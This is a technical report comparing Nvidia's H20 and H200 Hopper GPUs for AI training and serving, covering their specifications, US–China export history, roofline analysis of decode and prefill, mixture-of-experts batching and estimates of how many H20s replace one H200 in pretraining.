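# Nvidia's H20 and H200 compared for training and running AI models

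## The two chips, their specifications and their export history

The H20 and the H200 are graphics processing units (GPUs) that the American company Nvidia designed for data centres, where developers link thousands of them to train and run AI models. Both belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation, which preceded its current Blackwell chips. The H200 is the most powerful Hopper chip, while the H20 is a deliberately weakened one that Nvidia made so it could keep selling to China under US export limits. The United States has allowed both into China at different times, so the difference between them matters for export policy as well as engineering.

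A GPU's speed on AI work depends on how fast it does arithmetic and how fast it fetches the numbers it needs from memory. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point, and arithmetic speed is measured in FLOPs per second, or FLOP/s (1 TFLOP/s is a trillion FLOP/s). The numbers are stored in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor. Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes the chip can read from those stacks each second. The H200 does about 6.7 times as much arithmetic per second as the H20 but reads its memory only 1.2 times as fast, so its advantage depends on how much a job relies on each.

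### One processor, several products

Nvidia's documentation page *Supported GPUs* lists the H20, the H100 and the H200 with the same processor, the GH100. The H100 came first, in 2022, and the H200 followed in 2024. According to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a report from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, the H100 has five stacks of high-bandwidth memory and the H200 has six stacks of a more advanced kind. The H100 and H200 have the same computing power, so the H200 is in effect an H100 with more and faster memory.

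For the H20, Nvidia cut the arithmetic speed but kept the memory fast. *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023), published in November 2023 soon after the US tightened its export rules, reported that the H20 would run language models over 20% faster than the H100, despite having less than a sixth of its arithmetic speed. The H20 reads memory at 4.0 terabytes per second (TB/s) against the H100's 3.35, a ratio of about 1.2, and the speed of some AI work depends almost entirely on how fast the chip can read memory.

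Two more Hopper chips come up often in the evidence. The H20-141GB, also called the H20-3e, is a later version of the H20 with the H200's memory size and bandwidth but the H20's low arithmetic rate. The H800, an earlier chip for China, has the full Hopper arithmetic rate, but its links to other chips are slower than the H200's and its memory is smaller and slower. Chinese engineers have published many tests on the H800.

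### What developers do with the chips

*Pretraining* is the first stage of making a language model. The model processes a very large body of text, and its internal numbers, called parameters or weights, are adjusted to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). In *reinforcement learning*, which comes later, the model generates answers or series of actions, called rollouts. These are scored, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Serving*, or inference, means running the finished model for users.

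*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) describes two stages of serving that strain a chip in different ways. In *prefill*, the model processes the whole prompt at once, in large matrix multiplications that use each number fetched from memory many times, so arithmetic throughput limits this stage. In *decode*, the model produces its answer one token at a time. For a single user, it has to read its weights from memory again for every token and uses them only once per read, so memory bandwidth is the limit and the arithmetic units are idle much of the time. Reinforcement learning also involves a good deal of decode, because the model has to write its rollouts before they can be scored.

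The *KV cache* stores a record of earlier tokens (their "keys" and "values") that the model rereads for every new token. It grows with the length of the text and the number of users the chip serves at once. For Llama 3 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, Patel and Singh calculate a cache of 1.3 GB per conversation at about 4,000 tokens and 42.9 GB at 128,000. The model's weights take 140 GB.

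A *mixture-of-experts* model divides much of its network into parts called experts and sends each token through only a few of them. Mixtral 8×7B, for instance, has 46.7 billion parameters but uses only 12.9 billion per token. This reduces the arithmetic but not the memory space required, because all the experts have to stay loaded in case the next token uses them.

*Number formats* set how many bits a chip uses for each number. BF16 uses 16 bits, FP8 uses 8 and FP4 uses 4. Fewer bits mean faster arithmetic and less data to read from memory, but less precision. A 70-billion-parameter model takes 140 GB in BF16 and 70 GB in FP8. Hopper chips calculate twice as fast in FP8 as in BF16, but they can't calculate in FP4, a capability Nvidia added with Blackwell. IFP notes that a Hopper chip can still store a model's weights in FP4 and calculate with them in FP8, which gives it FP4's memory savings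 but not its faster arithmetic.

### The specifications

The figures below are for the SXM versions of the chips, which are modules mounted together on a server board, usually eight to a board. The arithmetic rates are dense peaks, the highest rates each chip can reach on ordinary matrices. NVLink is Nvidia's direct connection between the GPUs in a server.

| | H20 | H20-141GB | H800 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
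| BF16, dense (TFLOP/s) | 148 | 148 | 989 | 989 |
| FP8, dense (TFLOP/s) | 296 | 296 | 1,979 | 1,979 |
| Memory (GB) | 96 | 141 | 80 | 141 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 4.0 | 4.8 | 3.35 | 4.8 |
| NVLink bandwidth (GB/s) | 900 | – | 400 | 900 |
| Maximum power (W) | – | – | – | 700 |
| Reported rental price ($ per hour) | – | – | – | 1.22–2.05 |

The H20 and H800 columns use figures from *Together with SGLang* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), in which engineers at the Chinese company Ant Group describe how they serve a large model on H20s. The H200's memory, link speed and power come from Nvidia's product page, and its dense arithmetic rates come from *NVIDIA H200 SXM*, a specification page by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. The H20-141GB column combines the H20's arithmetic rates with the H200's memory.

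The H200 has 6.7 times the H20's arithmetic rate in either format, 1.5 times its memory and 1.2 times its memory bandwidth, with the same NVLink bandwidth. It differs from the H20-141GB only in arithmetic rate, so comparing those two chips better isolates the effect of arithmetic speed. A chip's ridge point is its arithmetic rate divided by its memory bandwidth. It is the number of operations per byte of memory traffic above which a job is limited by arithmetic rather than memory bandwidth.

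Other sources often give figures twice as large as these. Nvidia's own page lists the H200 at 1,979 TFLOP/s in BF16 and 3,958 in FP8, with a footnote on each format. The footnote reads "With sparsity" in the copy of the datasheet published by the server maker AMAX, *HPC DATASHEET NVIDIA H200* (2024). The chip reaches those rates only on matrices in which two of every four numbers are zero, in a regular pattern that lets the hardware skip them. Ordinary matrices have no such pattern, so the figures must be halved for them. The larger figures also appear in technical papers such as *Low-Rank GEMM* (2025), a paper on faster matrix multiplication, which gives the sparse figure of about 4 PFLOP/s (4,000 TFLOP/s) as the H200's peak FP8 rate.

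The figure 1,979 is easy to misread because it is both the H200's sparse rate in BF16 and its dense rate in FP8. Comparing Nvidia's 1,979 for BF16 with the H20's dense 148 makes the H200 look 13 times as fast, double the true ratio. Errors in the other direction are smaller. For example, IFP calls the H200 "almost 6x as powerful" as the H20, slightly below the ratio of their dense peaks.

Sources also report NVLink bandwidth differently. Nvidia quotes 900 GB/s for the H200, counting traffic in both directions, while SemiAnalysis quotes 450 GB/s for the same link, counting only one. The H20 machines that Zhang and colleagues describe have weaker connections between servers than the H800 machines, with four network links of 400 gigabits per second instead of eight. This matters little for a job that fits inside one server but a good deal for one that spreads over hundreds.

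Power and price are better documented for the H200 than for the chips made for China, which is why the table has dashes. SemiAnalysis estimates that an H200 rated at 700 W accounts for about 1.37 kW, including its share of the host computer, networking and cooling. The rental prices in the table also come from SemiAnalysis and are $1.22 an hour from the largest cloud companies and $2.05 at retail.

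### Where the H800 can stand in for the H200

Fewer published tests compare the H20 with the H200 than with the H800. The H800 and H200 have identical peak arithmetic rates, so an H800 should perform about as well as an H200 where arithmetic is the limit, as in prefill or the large matrix multiplications of pretraining. For such work, H800 results can stand in for H200 results, and so can H100 results. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, lists the same BF16 rate and NVLink speed for the H100 and the H200. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (2026), which measured both chips under different power limits, describes them as very similar except in their memory.

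When memory matters, results from the H800 understate the H200's performance. Nvidia's comparison of the H200 with the H100, which has the same 80 GB of memory and 3.35 TB/s of bandwidth as the H800, gives a rough idea of how much. In preliminary figures, Nvidia reports that one H200 serves Llama 2 70B, an earlier 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, 1.9 times as fast as one H100. The H100 handled 8 requests at a time and the H200 handled 32, each with a prompt of about 2,000 tokens and an answer of 128. The model fits on an 80 GB chip only if its weights take 8 bits each or fewer. At 8 bits they fill 70 GB, which leaves 10 GB free on the H100 and 71 GB on the H200. By Patel and Singh's figures for the model, each request needs roughly 0.7 GB of KV cache in 16-bit numbers, so 8 requests need about 6 GB and 32 need about 23 GB. The larger batch fits only on the H200 and probably accounts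 for most of the speed-up, since the H200's bandwidth is only 1.4 times the H100's and its arithmetic speed is the same.

The H800's slower NVLink also makes it slower than the H200 when a model is split across several GPUs. The GPUs have to exchange partial results constantly, and the H800 does this at less than half the H200's speed. The speed of a pretraining run on H800s is therefore a conservative estimate for the same run on H200s, which would go at least as fast.

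The H20 can beat an H800 at decode because it has more memory, higher memory bandwidth and faster NVLink. That result does not carry over to the H200, which equals or exceeds the H20 on all three measures. An H800 test can show how far the H20 falls behind in arithmetic, but a decode comparison needs measurements from the H200 itself, or at least a correction for the H200's memory.

Test results for the H800 also depend on which version was used. Nvidia lists an SXM version and a PCIe version, which is a card that fits an ordinary server slot. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture through Microbenchmarking and Multiple Level Analysis* (2025) tested a PCIe card with a bandwidth of 2.04 TB/s, about 40% below the SXM module's and half the H20's. H100s vary in bandwidth too, and the power-limit study lists its H100s at 2.41 TB/s rather than 3.35 TB/s. The H200 also has a slower PCIe version,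 the H200 NVL, with about 16% less arithmetic throughput.

### Export history

In April 2025 the Trump administration halted H20 sales to China by requiring a licence for them, and three months later it assured Nvidia that shipments could resume, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Chinese regulators then banned H20 imports, according to IFP. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if 25% of the proceeds went to the United States. In January 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule for reviewing licence applications case by case, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce Department official, told Congress on 14 July that there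 had been only "minimal exports". The first sizeable deliveries came in August, when ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s, according to a Financial Times report cited in Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China.

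Kress did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) puts the trade in licensed Hopper products before the halt at $2.4 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October. Reuters reported in November that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, while around 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports.

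Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for months for the H200 licences, returned as chief executive on 23 November. As of early December, there were no reports that shipments had resumed. *Nvidia's Huang returns to cheers in China, but political hurdles mount* (2026), on the site ChinaTechNews.com, described Washington tightening access to advanced chips while Chinese state-backed media renewed their calls for self-reliance. The Star's *Jensen Huang's return steadies Nvidia* (2026) also reported no sign of the curbs easing. At Huang's Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December, the chairman, Tim Scott, said of advanced chips going to China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

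## How arithmetic and memory bandwidth limit a chip

A chip can read some numbers from memory while it does arithmetic on others, so the slower of the two activities determines how long a job takes. Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2009), in *Roofline*, turned this observation into a model that engineers still use to estimate the highest speed a chip can reach:

attainable FLOP/s = min(peak FLOP/s, arithmetic intensity × memory bandwidth)

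The arithmetic intensity of a job is the number of FLOPs it performs for each byte it reads from memory. On a graph of speed against intensity, the formula gives a line that rises while memory bandwidth is the limit and goes flat at the chip's peak speed. The line flattens at the chip's ridge point, which separates bandwidth-bound jobs on the left from compute-bound jobs on the right.

A dot product, which multiplies two lists of numbers pair by pair and adds up the results, has a very low intensity. Each pair takes two FLOPs and, in BF16, four bytes, which gives 0.5 FLOPs per byte, the figure in JAX's *All About Rooflines*. At that intensity, the H20 can do at most 2 TFLOP/s and the H200 2.4 TFLOP/s, and most of the H200's arithmetic units sit idle. Multiplying two 8,192 × 8,192 BF16 matrices has an intensity of about 2,700 FLOPs per byte, high enough to keep either chip's arithmetic units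 busy.

### The ridge points

The H20's ridge point in FP8 is 296 TFLOP/s divided by 4.0 TB/s, or 74 FLOPs per byte. The H200's is 1,979 divided by 4.8, or 412. The same division gives the other figures in this table.

| Ridge point (FLOPs per byte) | H20 | H20-141GB | H800 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 37 | 31 | 295 | 206 |
| FP8 | 74 | 62 | 591 | 412 |

An FP8 job with an intensity below 74 is bandwidth-bound on both the H20 and the H200, so the H200 is 1.2 times as fast. Above 412, the job is compute-bound on both, and the H200 is 6.7 times as fast. Between those values, the job is compute-bound on the H20 but bandwidth-bound on the H200, so the H200's speed advantage grows as intensity rises.

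A chip with a low ridge point reaches its full arithmetic rate easily, but this is no advantage if that rate is low. At an intensity of 200, for example, the H20 could use all of its arithmetic capacity and the H200 less than half, yet the H200 would finish the job in a third of the time. Utilisation percentages are therefore a poor guide to which of the two chips is faster.

### A worked example

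Most of the arithmetic in a language model is multiplying a batch of tokens by matrices of weights. In decode, the batch contains one token from each conversation. In prefill and pretraining, it contains every token of the text the model is processing.

Each token needs one multiplication and one addition per weight, so a batch of B tokens needs 2B FLOPs per weight. An FP8 weight takes one byte, and the chip can read it once for the whole batch. The intensity is therefore about 2B FLOPs per byte. *Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* (2025), a paper from the Chinese AI company StepFun, gives the same figure. The H20 reaches its ridge point of 74 FLOPs per byte at a batch of 37, and the H200 reaches its ridge point of 412 at a batch of 206. These batch sizes are the same in BF16, which halves both the intensity and the ridge point.

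The table below applies the calculation to a model with 70 billion FP8 weights, which fit on either chip. It gives the shortest possible time for one pass through the weights.

| Batch (tokens) | H20 (ms) | H200 (ms) | H200's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.5 | 14.6 | 1.2 |
| 32 | 17.5 | 14.6 | 1.2 |
| 64 | 30.3 | 14.6 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 47.3 | 14.6 | 3.2 |
| 206 | 97.4 | 14.6 | 6.7 |
| 512 | 242.2 | 36.2 | 6.7 |

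Up to a batch size B of 37, adding tokens doesn't slow the H20, because it has to read all the weights however many tokens there are. Above 37, its time grows in proportion to B, while the H200's stays at 14.6 ms until B reaches 206. Between those two batch sizes, the H200 is about 0.032 × B times as fast as the H20.

The figure of 2B slightly overstates the intensity, because the chip also has to read the tokens' data and write the results. *LatentMoE* (2026), a paper on model design, gives a formula that includes this traffic. For an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix with one byte per number, the formula raises the H200's crossover from 206 to about 217 and barely changes the H20's.

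Storing the weights in 4 bits and calculating in FP8 has a larger effect. It halves the bytes per weight, which doubles the arithmetic intensity and lowers the crossovers to about 18 tokens on the H20 and 103 on the H200. Small batches then run up to twice as fast on both chips, but the H20 gains no speed at batches of 37 or more because arithmetic already limited it.

Prefill is usually far beyond both crossovers. Liu (2026) calculates in *Think Before You Grid-Search* that 16 H20s, running at half their peak arithmetic rate, would take at least 256 ms to process an 8,192-token prompt with a large mixture-of-experts model like DeepSeek-V3.2. Sixteen H100s, which have the same arithmetic rate as H200s, would take about 38 ms.

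Even when running the same model, the two chips are nearly equal at decode for a few users, but the H200 is much faster at prefill. A single number therefore can't express how much better the H200 is.

### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model needs larger batches than those above because each expert receives only part of the batch. The model in Liu's example has 256 experts in most layers and selects eight of them for each token. If the tokens spread evenly, each expert receives 1/32 of the batch. An expert still needs 37 tokens to reach the ridge point on an H20 and 206 on an H200, so the whole batch needs about 1,200 tokens on the H20 and 6,600 on the H200. *Opportunistic Expert Activation* (2025), which proposes a way to speed up decode in such models, also puts the necessary batch size in the thousands.

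With small batches the intensity rises slowly, because each new token tends to use more experts, whose weights the chip must also read. Liu gives the expected share of experts in use as 1 − (1 − 8/256)^B for a batch of B tokens, which is 3% for one token and 87% for 64. In a batch of 64, each expert in use processes only 2.3 tokens on average, an intensity of less than 5. The H200 would do this work about 1.2 times as fast as the H20, compared with 2.1 times for a model without experts at the same batch size.

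Liu also calculates a crossover for the whole model. The model has 671 billion weights but uses 37 billion per token, which puts the H20's crossover at about 670 tokens. The same method gives about 3,700 for the H200. These figures are lower than those for the experts alone because every token uses the rest of the model. They leave out the arithmetic of attention. Liu estimates that including it lowers the H20's crossover to about 225 tokens when each conversation is 8,000 tokens long.

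In practice, mixture-of-experts models do not spread tokens evenly across their experts. *Sieve* (2026), a paper on hardware for these models, found that many experts receive only one token or a few, and that a substantial share remain limited by memory bandwidth even in large batches. Popular experts in the same layer can be limited by arithmetic instead. The H200's advantage over the H20 can therefore differ from one expert to the next.

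The effect on prefill is much smaller. A single prompt of 8,192 tokens gives each expert 256 tokens on average, which is above the crossover for both chips.

### Achieved rates

Real chips fall short of the roofline's upper limit even on simple tests. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture through Microbenchmarking and Multiple Level Analysis* reports that the H800 PCIe card exceeded 95% of its peak throughput when every number in the matrices was zero. With random numbers, the card reached its 350 W power limit and lowered its clock speed, and sustained throughput in the main formats fell to roughly 77–82% of peak. Large matrix multiplications in a 16-bit format ran at close to 600 TFLOP/s, 79% of the card's peak. Memory reads and writes reached 91% of the rated bandwidth.

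On a cluster of H20s, Liu measured 89% of peak FP8 arithmetic and 81% of the rated memory bandwidth. Those rates would move the H20's crossover only from 37 tokens to about 41. If an H200 sustained 80% of its peak, its advantage in compute-bound work would be about 6 times instead of 6.7. The SXM version of the H200 has twice the H800 card's power limit, so it may lose less, but power still affects it. In *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode*, Ma, Afzal and colleagues (2026) ran an H200 with a 600 W limit, and its clock fell to 1.5–1.6 GHz during prefill's matrix multiplications, compared with nearly 2 GHz for light work.

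The gap in arithmetic use between prefill and decode is much larger than these losses. Siavashi, Maguire and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper*, measured four models on an H100 NVL, an H100 version whose BF16 ridge point of 214 is close to the H200's. In prefill, a hardware counter showed the arithmetic units at 92% of peak activity during the main matrix multiplications. In decode with batches of one to eight, the figure was 7.9%, while memory traffic ran at about 64% of its peak. The roofline predicts this pattern for bandwidth-bound work.

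The counter overstates useful arithmetic, however. The matrix instruction that Siavashi and colleagues studied always processes 64 rows, so with a batch of one it fills the other 63 with zeros, which the counter registers as work. At a batch of 32, the counter can show the units as busy even though half of what they process is padding. This overcounting probably explains much of the gap between the crossover they measured, at batches of about 25 to 49, and the 214 that the ridge point implies.

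Padding a batch to 64 rows would slow an H20 but not an H200. It would put the batch above the H20's crossover of 37, so each multiplication would take about 1.7 times as long as reading the weights. Software can avoid most of this loss by swapping the two sides of the multiplication, because the instruction accepts blocks as narrow as eight on the other side. Ma and colleagues found padding to a width of eight in their tests on the H200, which would leave the H20 well below its crossover.

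### Software overhead

A GPU runs a model as a long series of small programs called kernels, and it can sit idle while the host computer launches the next one. Ma and colleagues tested models of about 4 billion parameters on an H200, with software set to launch each kernel separately. While decoding answers of about 1,000 tokens, the chip ran kernels less than half the time with every model and batch size tested. For Meta's Llama 3 8B, Siavashi and colleagues estimate that launches take about 30% of decode time but only 1% of prefill time. Recording the series of kernels in advance reduces this overhead.

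Ma and colleagues also lowered the H200's processor clock from 1,980 to 780 MHz, which cuts the arithmetic rate by about 60% but leaves the memory at full speed. Nvidia made a similar but larger cut to arithmetic in the H20. With answers of about 1,000 tokens, decode throughput fell by about 1% or less in nearly every case, and by 4% at worst. At 390 MHz, a fivefold cut, two of the five models slowed down even with a single user. The experiment is good evidence that decode at batches of up to 32 needs little of the H200's arithmetic capacity. It probably understates the effect of the slower clock, though, because longer kernels could use up time in which the chip would otherwise have been idle. Faster software would leave less idle time to absorb the slowdown.

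### Links between chips

The roofline formula omits the time chips spend exchanging data. Liu estimates this time for 16 H20s that share a DeepSeek-type model and serve 64 conversations of 8,000 tokens each. In one common arrangement, each decode step needs 19.7 ms of memory reading, 3.0 ms of arithmetic and 8.9 ms of communication. The step would take 19.7 ms if all three overlapped perfectly and 31.6 ms if none did. The communication figure uses rates Liu measured on a real cluster, where links rated at about 100 GB/s carried the necessary exchanges at an effective 43 GB/s.

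Network links between servers can also keep a chip from reaching its ridge point. A mixture-of-experts model needs a very large batch, and its tokens must travel between servers to reach the right experts. StepFun calculates the minimum share of its experts that a model must use per token for a chip to run near its full arithmetic rate without waiting for the network, given a target of 50 ms per token and eight 400-gigabit links per server. For a model with DeepSeek-V3's dimensions, the minimum is 0.7% on an H20 and 5.8% on an H800. The same formula gives about 4% for an H200. DeepSeek-V3 uses about 3.5%, so on these assumptions the network would keep an H200 from using its full arithmetic rate in decode, but not an H20.

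### Memory capacity

A batch also has to fit in memory. In the arrangement Liu analyses, the 16 H20s can hold only about 70 conversations of 8,000 tokens, fewer than the 225 needed to make the work compute-bound. Dividing the model among the chips differently raises the limit to about 644.

Memory capacity can widen the H200's lead even when both chips are bandwidth-bound. A 70-billion-parameter model in FP8 leaves 26 GB free on an H20 and 71 GB on an H200. At Patel and Singh's figure of 1.3 GB of KV cache per conversation of about 4,000 tokens, the H20 has room for 20 conversations and the H200 for 54. With memory full, reading the weights and caches for one decode step takes about 24 ms on the H20 and 29 ms on the H200. The H200 would therefore produce about 2.2 times as many tokens per second, although its bandwidth is only 1.2 times as high.

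## Pretraining: how many H20s replace one H200

Pretraining takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, so the H20 is much slower at it than the H200. At their dense peaks, one H200 does the work of 6.7 H20s. Real pretraining runs never reach a chip's peak, and the H20 may come closer to its own peak than the H200 does. The actual replacement ratio therefore depends on each chip's utilisation, the share of its peak that it achieves in practice.

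### Why pretraining is compute-bound

In pretraining, as in prefill, the chip uses each weight it reads from memory to process many tokens. *Performance Modeling and Workload Analysis of Distributed Large Language Model Training* (Kundu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes the matrices in training as square or nearly square, which gives them a high arithmetic intensity.

Pretraining is usually compute-bound even for mixture-of-experts models, despite their lower intensity. *MegaScale-MoE* (Jin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes the software that ByteDance uses to train such models. The paper's main test model has 352 billion parameters, and each layer sends a token to three of its 32 experts. A single sequence of 8,192 tokens gives each expert 768 tokens on average. Multiplying those tokens by one of the expert's 4,096-by-14,336 weight matrices has an intensity of about 620 FLOPs per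 byte in BF16, well above the ridge points of both the H20 (37) and the H200 (206).

Some training steps, such as normalising values between layers and sorting tokens by expert, remain bandwidth-bound because they need little arithmetic per byte. These steps take almost as long on an H200 as on an H20.

### How many chips a run needs

Developers estimate the arithmetic in a training run with a simple rule:

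training FLOPs ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 2023 paper *Inverse Scaling* credits this rule to a 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues. The 6 comes from adding the two passes of a training step. The forward pass, in which the model predicts the next token, takes two FLOPs per parameter. The backward pass takes four, because the chip has to trace the error back through every layer and also work out how to change each weight.

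For a mixture-of-experts model, the rule includes only the parameters that each token uses, as in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The rule leaves out the attention arithmetic that compares tokens with one another, which was about 2% of the total in Beam's pretraining but is a larger share when sequences are longer.

The number of chips follows from the total:

chips = total FLOPs / (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × seconds)

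A pretraining run of 10^26 FLOPs that has to finish in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, needs about 29,000 H200s at 40% utilisation in BF16, where each sustains about 396 TFLOP/s. At the same utilisation, an H20 sustains only 59 TFLOP/s, so the run needs about 195,000 of them. If the H20s reached 60%, the run would need about 130,000.

A run of this size is realistic for a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) reports that most of the Claude models the American company Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 paper, is now Anthropic's chief science officer. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) writes that Anthropic later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement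 learning, so pretraining alone took less. Vladimir Nesov notes in a reply that the statement covers only "most" of the models, so the largest could have used more than that.

Assuming 40% utilization is reasonable for a large run on Hopper chips. Meta's technical report on Llama 3 (2024) gives 38–43% for a 405-billion-parameter model on up to 16,384 H100s. Smaller runs can reach higher utilization. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a paper on filtering dangerous material out of training data, reports 558 TFLOP/s per H100, or 56%. Utilization is often lower for mixture-of-experts models, and Jin and colleagues report 28–32% for their 352-billion-parameter model on H800s.

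These percentages count only the FLOPs that the model strictly needs. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026), a study of training for mixture-of-experts models, describes several ways real runs lose time. To save memory, software may discard the intermediate results of the forward pass and recalculate them for the backward pass. Redoing the whole forward pass adds a third to the arithmetic, and this extra work does not count towards utilisation. Chips can also sit idle while the host computer prepares the next batch of text or while tokens travel between servers.

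### How utilisation changes the ratio

The number of H20s needed to replace one H200 is 6.7 times the H200's utilisation divided by the H20's. The table applies this formula to the same run of 10^26 FLOPs in 100 days. Its last row assumes the H20s run at 100% utilisation, so it gives the lowest possible ratio for BF16.

| H20 utilisation | H20s for the run | H20s per H200, if the H200 reaches 30% | 40% | 50% |
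|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 260,700 | 6.7 | 8.9 | 11.1 |
| 40% | 195,500 | 5.0 | 6.7 | 8.4 |
| 50% | 156,400 | 4.0 | 5.3 | 6.7 |
| 60% | 130,300 | 3.3 | 4.5 | 5.6 |
| 100% | 78,200 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 3.3 |

There is some direct evidence that the H20 achieves higher utilisation in small clusters. Jin and colleagues trained Mixtral 8×7B on 32 H20s, 32 H800s and 32 A100s, an older Nvidia chip with a BF16 peak of 312 TFLOP/s. Utilisation fell as the chips' arithmetic rate rose. They attribute this to the bandwidth-bound steps, which take up a larger share of the time when a chip finishes its arithmetic sooner. The large matrix multiplications also become less efficient, because memory can't supply data fast enough. The *Beam Model Technical Report* fits this pattern, with only 21% utilisation on chips that have a BF16 peak of 2,250 TFLOP/s, although its model and software were different.

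The links between chips favour the H20 as well. It has the same NVLink speed as the H200 but takes 6.7 times as long over its arithmetic, so its software has more time to move data in the background. Jin and colleagues give a formula for how long an expert's arithmetic takes compared with the transfer of its tokens:

arithmetic time / transfer time ≈ 1.5 × expert width × link bandwidth / peak FLOP/s

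The width is the size of the expert's inner layer. When the result is above 1, the arithmetic takes long enough to hide the transfer. DeepSeekMoE, a small model in the paper's tests, has narrow experts with a width of 1,408. At NVLink's one-way speed of 450 GB/s, the formula gives about 6.4 for the H20 and just under 1 for the H200, so any delay in the transfer leaves the H200's arithmetic units idle.

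Mixtral's experts are ten times as wide, and both chips can easily hide the transfers within a server. The links between servers are much slower. With one 400-gigabit link per H200 and half a link per H20, as in the machines Zhang and colleagues describe, Mixtral's experts score about 1.1 on the H200 and 3.6 on the H20. DeepSeekMoE's experts score below 1 on both chips, so even an H20 would spend time waiting for data.

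Another measurement by Jin and colleagues helps estimate how large this advantage could be. Communication took 32% of the training time for one of ByteDance's internal models on Hopper chips. If the other 68% was all arithmetic, and communication would take just as long on an H20, the H20 would need 0.68 × 6.7 + 0.32, or about 4.9 times as long as the faster chip. If the faster chip had reached 40% utilisation, the H20 would reach about 55%. Software that overlaps more of the communication with arithmetic on the faster chip brings the ratio back towards 6.7.

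### The cost of using more chips

That estimate compares clusters with the same number of chips. To finish in the same time as an H200 cluster, an H20 cluster must be several times larger, and larger clusters lose efficiency. When Jin and colleagues increased the number of H800s from 240 to 1,440 without changing the batch size, utilisation fell from 32.5% to 27.9%, so six times as many chips trained the model only 5.2 times as fast. *MegaScale* (2024), which describes an earlier ByteDance system, reports a smaller drop, from 59.1% to 55.2%, as the number of GPUs rose to 12,288.

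Jin and colleagues attribute the loss to how large models are divided among chips. Each group of chips holds some of the model's layers and passes small portions of the batch to the next group, like an assembly line. Chips at the end are idle while the line fills, and chips at the start are idle while it empties. When the same batch is split among more lines, each line processes fewer portions and spends a larger share of its time filling and emptying. A slower chip doesn't reduce this loss, because the idle time lengthens along with the arithmetic.

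A larger batch would avoid the problem. When Jin and colleagues increased the batch in proportion to the number of chips, throughput grew almost linearly. But the developer can't choose the batch to suit the hardware alone, because the model learns less from each token when batches are very large. In *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), the Ling team at the Chinese company Ant Group found that the best batch size depended mainly on the run's total compute. Their experiments were far smaller than a frontier run, but the result suggests that the best batch for 10^26 FLOPs would be about the same on either chip.

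The team's large model, Ling-Plus, used batches of up to 8,960 sequences of about 4,000 tokens each, or 37 million tokens. A batch that size would give each chip about 1,250 tokens per step if split across 29,000 H200s, but only about 190 if split across 195,000 H20s. A frontier run might use a larger batch, but each H20 would still have less than a sixth of an H200's share. More chips would have to work on each sequence, which would require more communication between them.

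Larger clusters also fail more often. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on its 16,384 H100s, or one about every three hours. At the same failure rate per chip, 29,000 H200s would have an interruption every hour and three-quarters, and 195,000 H20s would have one every 16 minutes. Each interruption can waste more time than the repair takes. In the Beam run, the slow period after each restart reduced average utilisation from 21% to 18%. A developer with 195,000 H20s would need software that lets most of the cluster continue when one part fails.

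At 40% utilisation, the larger H20 cluster would have about 4.5 times the total memory of the H200 cluster, which could save it from recalculating intermediate results. The gain is probably small, because when Jin and colleagues recalculated only selected parts on H800s, the memory for those results fell by about half and performance changed by less than 0.5%.

No published test measures the net result of these effects on a frontier-sized run. The closest comparison is from reinforcement learning, where *AREAL-HEX* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) found that five H20s could not match one H800 at updating the model. For pretraining in BF16, replacing one H200 seems most likely to take roughly five to seven H20s. If the H200s reached 40% utilisation, about four H20s would be enough only at well above 60% utilisation, which would be hard to sustain on a very large cluster.

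### A check from DeepSeek-V3

The calculation so far uses BF16, but Hopper chips can also train in FP8, which doubles the peak of both the H20 and the H200. The best-known example is DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained on 2,048 H800s. According to its technical report (2024), pretraining took 2.664 million H800-hours for 14.8 trillion tokens, and the model uses 37 billion parameters per token. The rate per chip follows from these figures:

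- 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOPs
- 2.664 million hours × 3,600 = 9.6 billion chip-seconds
- 3.3 × 10^24 / 9.6 billion ≈ 340 TFLOP/s per chip

As a check on this figure, *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), which describes Nvidia's training software, reports 368 TFLOP/s per chip for training the same model in FP8 on 1,024 H100s. The test forced tokens to spread evenly across the experts, which makes the work easier than in a real run.

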